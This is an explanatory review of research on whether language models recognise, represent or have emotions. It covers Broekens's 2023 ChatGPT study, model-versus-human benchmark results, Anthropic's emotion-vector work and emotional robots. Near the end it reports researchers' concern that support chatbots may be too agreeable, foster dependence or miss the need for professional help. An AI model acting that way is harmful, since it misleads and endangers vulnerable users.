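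| | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Error in strength of negative feeling | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Error in strength of positive feeling | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Negative emotion labels (F1) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Positive emotion labels (F1) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| Explanations judged consistent with the narrator's | 45% | 57% | 57% |
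| Explanations judged closest to the narrator's | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The two strongest models beat human observers on most measures, including strength of feeling, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had struggled in the coin game. This result should be read with caution for two reasons. The human figures are the average performance of individual observers, each with their own quirks, and a model that approximates the average observer will tend to make smaller errors than a typical individual. The accounts also often name the feelings, because the chatbot asked narrators how the situation had left them feeling, so predicting the labels tests reading as well as inference.

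Sun and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that models explain appraisals less well than people do. The two evaluators chose people's explanations as the closest only slightly more often than the models', and they clearly favoured the models on consistency. They also agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, particularly on which explanation was closest.

Their examples are more informative. One narrator, whose friend's elderly mother had died, wrote that the event neither helped nor hurt. A human observer assumed it had hurt, while Claude correctly answered that it hadn't really. But when a basketball fan explained that he had no control over a game because he was only watching it from home, Claude described him as "completely powerless and frustrated". The researchers noticed similar exaggeration in the models' other explanations.

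Models did best at judging how much an event mattered, and worst at judging responsibility, control and certainty. GPT-5.2's error in judging whether someone else was responsible was 0.451, compared with 0.402 for people. This fits *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), which found that models inferring emotions relied mainly on the outcome and its fairness, and hardly at all on who was accountable. The exam stories could not have shown this weakness, because chatOCC has no rule about responsibility.

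Accurate appraisals did not guarantee accurate emotion labels either. PsyLLM, a model trained on synthetic counselling conversations, had the lowest error of any model on appraisal ratings (0.349) but chose labels less accurately than Claude or GPT-5.2. A model can apparently label an emotion correctly without working through the appraisals that are supposed to produce it.

Sun and colleagues tested this connection by adding explanations to the prompt. Every model's appraisal ratings improved when the prompt included the narrator's own explanation. When an observer's conflicting explanation replaced it, Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen mostly shifted their ratings in the expected direction. But most of the models' predictions got worse when they first wrote explanations themselves. GPT-5.2's score for negative labels fell by 0.103, and Claude's by 0.055. Sun and colleagues ran all of these tests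 with the models' built-in reasoning modes switched off, though a pilot had found no significant benefit from using them. The models could use a good appraisal when someone supplied it, as ChatGPT had used the rules about Anne, but they were worse at producing one.

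## What Broekens concludes about language models and human-AI interaction

Broekens and colleagues draw conclusions that go well beyond ChatGPT's scores, and the evidence for them varies a good deal. They argue that skill with emotions comes from learning to predict text, that the model contains some internal representation of feeling, and that it could add the contextual understanding that older emotion models lacked. More cautiously, they suggest that researchers could use ChatGPT to prepare experiments.

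### Does the ability come from predicting text?

The paper's main conclusion is that the ability to solve complex emotional tasks "emerges from language-based token prediction" (a token is a word or part of a word). Nobody had trained ChatGPT specifically to rate dominance or apply OCC rules, yet it could do both reasonably well.

But OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT on conversations and rewarded it for replies that people preferred, and either step could have taught it something about feelings. People probably preferred replies that dealt sensibly with a worried or angry user. To separate the causes, the researchers would have needed to run the same tests on the model before this training. They acknowledge part of the problem by noting that the effect of such training on unfamiliar tasks is unknown and that their results may not hold for later models.

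A later experiment by Shu, Joshi and colleagues, *Fluent but Unfeeling*, provides better evidence. It took Reddit posts in which people described their own feelings, removed the emotion words, and had 14 models fill them in. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 trained only to fill in missing words, chose the exact word 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o, which is far larger and had been through conversation training, did so 31.3% of the time. The task favours RoBERTa because it matches its training, but the results do show that a model can learn a fair amount from text alone about which feelings go with which situations. It is still unclear whether that is enough for harder tasks, such as following the OCC rules.

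"Emergence" can also mean that an ability is missing in small models and appears in large ones. Broekens and colleagues tested only one model, so their study can't show this.

They also connect their results to a view in psychology that language is inseparable from emotion in human adults. They say their work does not prove this view, because a language model has only language to work with and people have more.

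### What is inside the model

Broekens and colleagues inferred a latent representation of affect from ChatGPT's outputs, mainly the words it matched to situations and the stories it generated. This evidence is indirect because a model could produce a suitable word or story in many ways, and the researchers state that they did not study the mechanisms behind the answers.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later looked for such representations in one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each emotion in a list of 171. They then recorded the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged these lists and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result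 was a vector, which is a direction in the model's internal space.

The vectors were arranged much as psychologists would expect. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the axis along which the vectors varied most correlated at 0.81 with valence, and the next axis correlated at 0.66 with arousal. The researchers were not very surprised, because they thought a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might show a similar pattern.

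Their other tests are more convincing. In one, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and want more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. At the dangerous dose, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the message was just as cheerful. In another test, they added emotion vectors to the model's activations while it chose between pairs of activities. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity made the model choose it more often, and adding the "hostile" vector made it choose it less often. The vectors therefore influence what the model does.

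*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the valence finding in two open models, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76. The arousal finding is less secure. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in two open models, the match with human arousal depended more on which stories the researchers used. A vector for negative feeling might also be detecting unpleasant topics, such as funerals, instead of the feeling itself. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) controlled for topic and still found a signal for valence.

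Broekens and colleagues were probably right that language models represent affect internally, although the direct evidence comes from later models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes some of this evidence, research from 2025 that located emotion representations within models in a way consistent with appraisal theory.

The emotion vectors in Claude represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text. They don't continuously track how a particular person feels, though the model can still use earlier parts of the conversation.

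### A translator for older systems

Broekens and colleagues sum up the paper's most practical idea as "Symbolic AI is dead, long live symbolic AI!" They propose that a language model could connect the explicit symbols and rules of symbolic AI, like those of the OCC model, to real situations. VU Amsterdam describes the same idea as using the language model as an interpreter between people and artificial agents.

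Suppose that a woman tells her robot, "My sister's biopsy came back, and it's nothing." She doesn't name a feeling. A system that combined a language model with the GAMYGDALA engine could work like this:

1. The language model identifies the outcome at stake, a serious illness, and records that the woman dreads it (utility −1).
2. After an earlier conversation about a lump, it had put the likelihood of this outcome at 0.7. It now recognises that "it's nothing" rules the illness out, so the likelihood falls to 0.
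3. The engine calculates that the news is desirable (−1 × −1 = 1) and that the emotion has an intensity of 0.7 (1 × the change of 0.7). Something undesirable that seemed likely has not happened, so the emotion is relief.
4. The language model receives "relief, 0.7" and writes a suitable reply.

If the robot offers condolences instead, its designer can check whether the language model misinterpreted the news or the engine applied the wrong rule. This is much harder when a language model produces the reply directly.

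The study did not build such a system, though. In the chatOCC experiment, ChatGPT interpreted the story and applied the rules in a single answer, without passing its interpretation to a separate program. It recognised that failing an exam is undesirable, which is encouraging for step 1. But the experiment provides no evidence that a model can supply sensible numbers like 0.7, and the engine would process a wrong number the same way as a right one.

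It's also unclear whether the extra steps would make the system more accurate. In the CAREBench tests, most predictions got worse when models first wrote out their appraisals. Shu and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step lowered their accuracy by about four percentage points on average. A designer might still accept lower accuracy for a system that is easier to inspect.

A language model also connects the rules only to a description of events. Because the woman mentioned the biopsy, the robot can work out that she is relieved. If she had come home and said nothing, it would have had no text to interpret.

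### Preparing material for experiments

Psychologists often need large sets of sentences or pictures with known emotional effects, and collecting human ratings for them is slow. Broekens and colleagues suggest that a language model could help rate or write this material, at least when its emotional meaning is not the main subject of the experiment. They also state that a model is not a valid substitute for standardised expert evaluation.

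VU Amsterdam's summary leaves out this reservation and presents the paper as showing that language models can be used for "stimulus validation and creation". The paper's own version is better supported, because one expert checked only nine invented stories in the study, which is too little to show that a model can validate stimuli.

Ogg and colleagues found that models' ratings of single words agree strongly with average human ratings, so using a model for rough sorting is reasonable. Finer work risks bias, because models separate emotions more neatly than people do. If a model both writes and rates the material, the experiment may use unusually clear-cut cases and produce clearer results than ordinary situations would.

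The Anthropic study shows how much labour a model can save. Claude wrote 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, about 205,000 in total, and the researchers checked 300 by hand. Using generated stories was sensible because the researchers wanted to know what the model itself associated with each emotion. But if the arousal results depend on the choice of stories, researchers can't treat generated material as neutral.

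### Robots that show emotions

Broekens and colleagues expected their findings to matter for social robots. In the same year, Mishra, Verdonschot and colleagues tested a related idea in *Real-time emotion generation in human-robot dialogue using large language models* (2023), using Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the last two turns of a conversation, and it selected the robot's emotion from happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and neutral. The robot then made the corresponding face.

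The researchers recruited 47 people and analysed the results of 43. Each person played three games in which they sorted pictures from least to most positive and discussed them with the robot. In one game the robot's face showed the emotion the model chose, in another it showed an opposite emotion, and in the third it stayed neutral.

People found the robot more human-like with the matching face than with the neutral one, and rated it higher on questions about understanding and feeling emotions. But the matching face did not leave a significantly more positive impression than the neutral face. When asked which game they liked most, 23 people chose the one with the matching face, 15 the one with the neutral face and 3 the one with the opposite face.

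People also sorted the pictures more accurately with the matching face. Mishra and colleagues take this as a benefit of appropriate emotion, but the face may instead have given hints about the pictures. If so, the opposite face should have misled people, but their scores with it were not significantly lower than with the neutral face. The analysis also appears to treat several results from the same person as independent, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

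The experiment doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could tell what the players felt, because its task was to choose the robot's emotion.

Mishra's robot showed one emotion at a time and paused for about a second to show each one. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a robot's face continuously, using the language model's internal activity as it produced each token. To find a direction for valence, they averaged the model's vectors for 50 very positive words and subtracted the average for 50 very negative ones. They did the same for arousal and dominance. The face began to move after 0.96 seconds, compared with about 10 seconds when they ran Mishra's method on their own robot.

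Dominance was again the weakest of the three scales, with the lowest correlation in all six language models they checked (0.57 to 0.71). The robot's face did not use the dominance scale, partly because people traditionally express dominance through posture.

When the valence of a reply shifted, the robot's face moved in the right direction 87.5% of the time, and observers preferred it to a fixed or scrambled expression in 83.5% of cases. The first figure measures how well the face followed the model, not whether the expression suited the listener, so a robot that smiled at bad news could score just as well if its smile followed the model's reply.

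### Reading one person

A robot or chatbot usually talks to one person, but the ratings that ChatGPT matched in 2023 are averages. For example, five people who fail the same exam might rate the experience 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7 for valence on the nine-point scale, where the person who answered 7 wanted an excuse to leave the course. A model that answers 3 matches the average, but it is exactly right about only one person and badly wrong about another. If it did this for 120 situations, its correlation with the average ratings would be 1, however much people differed.

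Averaging cancels out individual differences, so even a perfect match with the average is no evidence that a model can detect them. To detect them, a model needs information about the person's goals and history. In Tak and Gratch's test, GPT-4 matched the average reader better than it matched the writer.

The Reddit test by Shu and colleagues is more relevant here, because its answer key is the words people chose for their own feelings. It covers 33,679 posts and 251 emotions. GPT-4o gave the writer's exact word 31% of the time, and 36% when the prompt included four similar examples. Exact matching is harsh, since "grateful" counts as wrong if the writer put "thankful". The researchers also compared the words' associations with eight basic emotions and with positive and negative sentiment. Without examples, the associations of GPT-4o's word fully matched those of the writer's word 39% of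 the time.

The best models overused general words such as "anxious" and "frustrated", and they often chose words that were too mild, such as "afraid" instead of "terrified" or "angry" instead of "furious".

Three emotion experts then compared GPT-4o's word with the writer's, without knowing which was which, in 213 cases where the two words differed in their associations. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89, though they often disagreed with each other. So the experts found GPT-4o's answers about as convincing as what the writers had said about themselves. This could be a problem in a conversation about someone's feelings, because a wrong guess may sound reasonable.

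Many people already have such conversations. Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear* describes how Natalia Amat Lefort, Flor Miriam Plaza del Arco and two colleagues surveyed 4,600 people in several European countries. Broekens was not one of the researchers. Those who used AI for emotional support mostly wanted help with stress and anxiety, and often with relationship problems. People with higher incomes were more likely to use it this way, although the researchers had expected AI to make support more accessible to everyone.

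They point out that chatbots are always available and often free, but may be too agreeable, encourage dependence or fail to recognise when someone needs professional help. The survey is evidence of demand but not of benefit, because the article does not report whether people felt better afterwards.

### Processing an emotion and having one

The 2023 paper claims that ChatGPT can process information about emotions, not that it has emotions. The paper sometimes uses "understanding", but for tasks such as matching words to situations.

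Broekens had earlier proposed a theory of what having an emotion involves. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, argued that all emotions are manifestations of a signal used in learning from reward. This signal, the temporal difference error, measures how much better or worse a situation has just become than expected. In its standard form, it is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

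Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value the agent expected from its previous situation, and V(s′) is the value it expects from the new one. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In the theory, a positive error is joy and a negative error is distress. Hope and fear are the same errors for imagined future events, and disappointment and relief correct what the agent had anticipated.

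In one of Broekens's examples, someone gives flowers and gets a happy reaction. Suppose the reaction is worth 10, nothing else matters, and the giver corrects half of the error each time. The first three errors are 10, 5 and 2.5, so the joy fades as the reaction becomes familiar. By then the giver expects 8.75. If there is no happy reaction the next time, the error is −8.75, which is distress.

Broekens defined emotions as positive or negative experiences that provide feedback for future behaviour and have a basis in bodily sensations, so his theory also requires more than a number. On this view, a naturally evolved species that learns from such errors would have at least a rudimentary form of emotion.

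The 2023 paper does not apply the 2018 theory to ChatGPT, so what follows is an inference from the two texts, not Broekens's stated view. Under the 2018 theory, ChatGPT described an emotion without having one when it answered that Anne felt fear before her exam. Nothing had become better or worse for ChatGPT, and the answer did not change how it would behave in the next session.

ChatGPT's training complicates this a little because it included reinforcement learning, which can involve similar errors. But those errors concerned the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not Anne's exam, and ChatGPT had no body.

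The theory also led Broekens to propose robots that learn by trial and error and show emotions that reflect their own progress. A robot might look distressed when an action turns out worse than expected, and its owner's reaction would then help it learn. In Mishra's experiment, by contrast, the robot looked happy because a language model had selected happiness to suit the conversation.

The vectors in Claude don't settle whether newer models have emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion, and they stress that these don't imply subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, consider even the functional evidence mixed, because the vectors influence Claude's output but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation as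 emotions do in living things.

### Public talks and popular belief

Broekens has also discussed these subjects in public, but the announcements contain mostly questions. Visit Leiden's *Science Café "Does ChatGPT understand your emotions?"* lists common criticisms of chatbots as topics for the evening, including that they only pretend to like their users and can't understand feelings because they aren't alive, along with the question of whether people should value a comforting response from an AI. The announcement does not include Broekens's answers.

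The same is true of two podcast episodes. Leiden University's *Robots & Emotions, are we moving from AI to EI?* raises the question of whether robots can feel joy or guilt, and mentions the European AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in education and the workplace. *AI, revolution or bubble?*, from LIACS, Leiden's computer science institute, features Broekens and Thomas Moerland, who helped test the 2018 theory in simulations. Its summary includes the question of how to keep increasingly powerful systems safe, but doesn't attribute an answer to either of them.

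The 2023 paper's ethics statement warns that the work could have a major impact on popular belief about the psychological capabilities of language models, and repeats that the study is exploratory. VU Amsterdam's summary, which announced "emergent capabilities in the affective domain", does not use the word "exploratory".

Mishra's experiment shows how easily such beliefs can form. The researchers deliberately made the robot smile while it discussed a sad picture, and one participant thought it was hiding its sadness.
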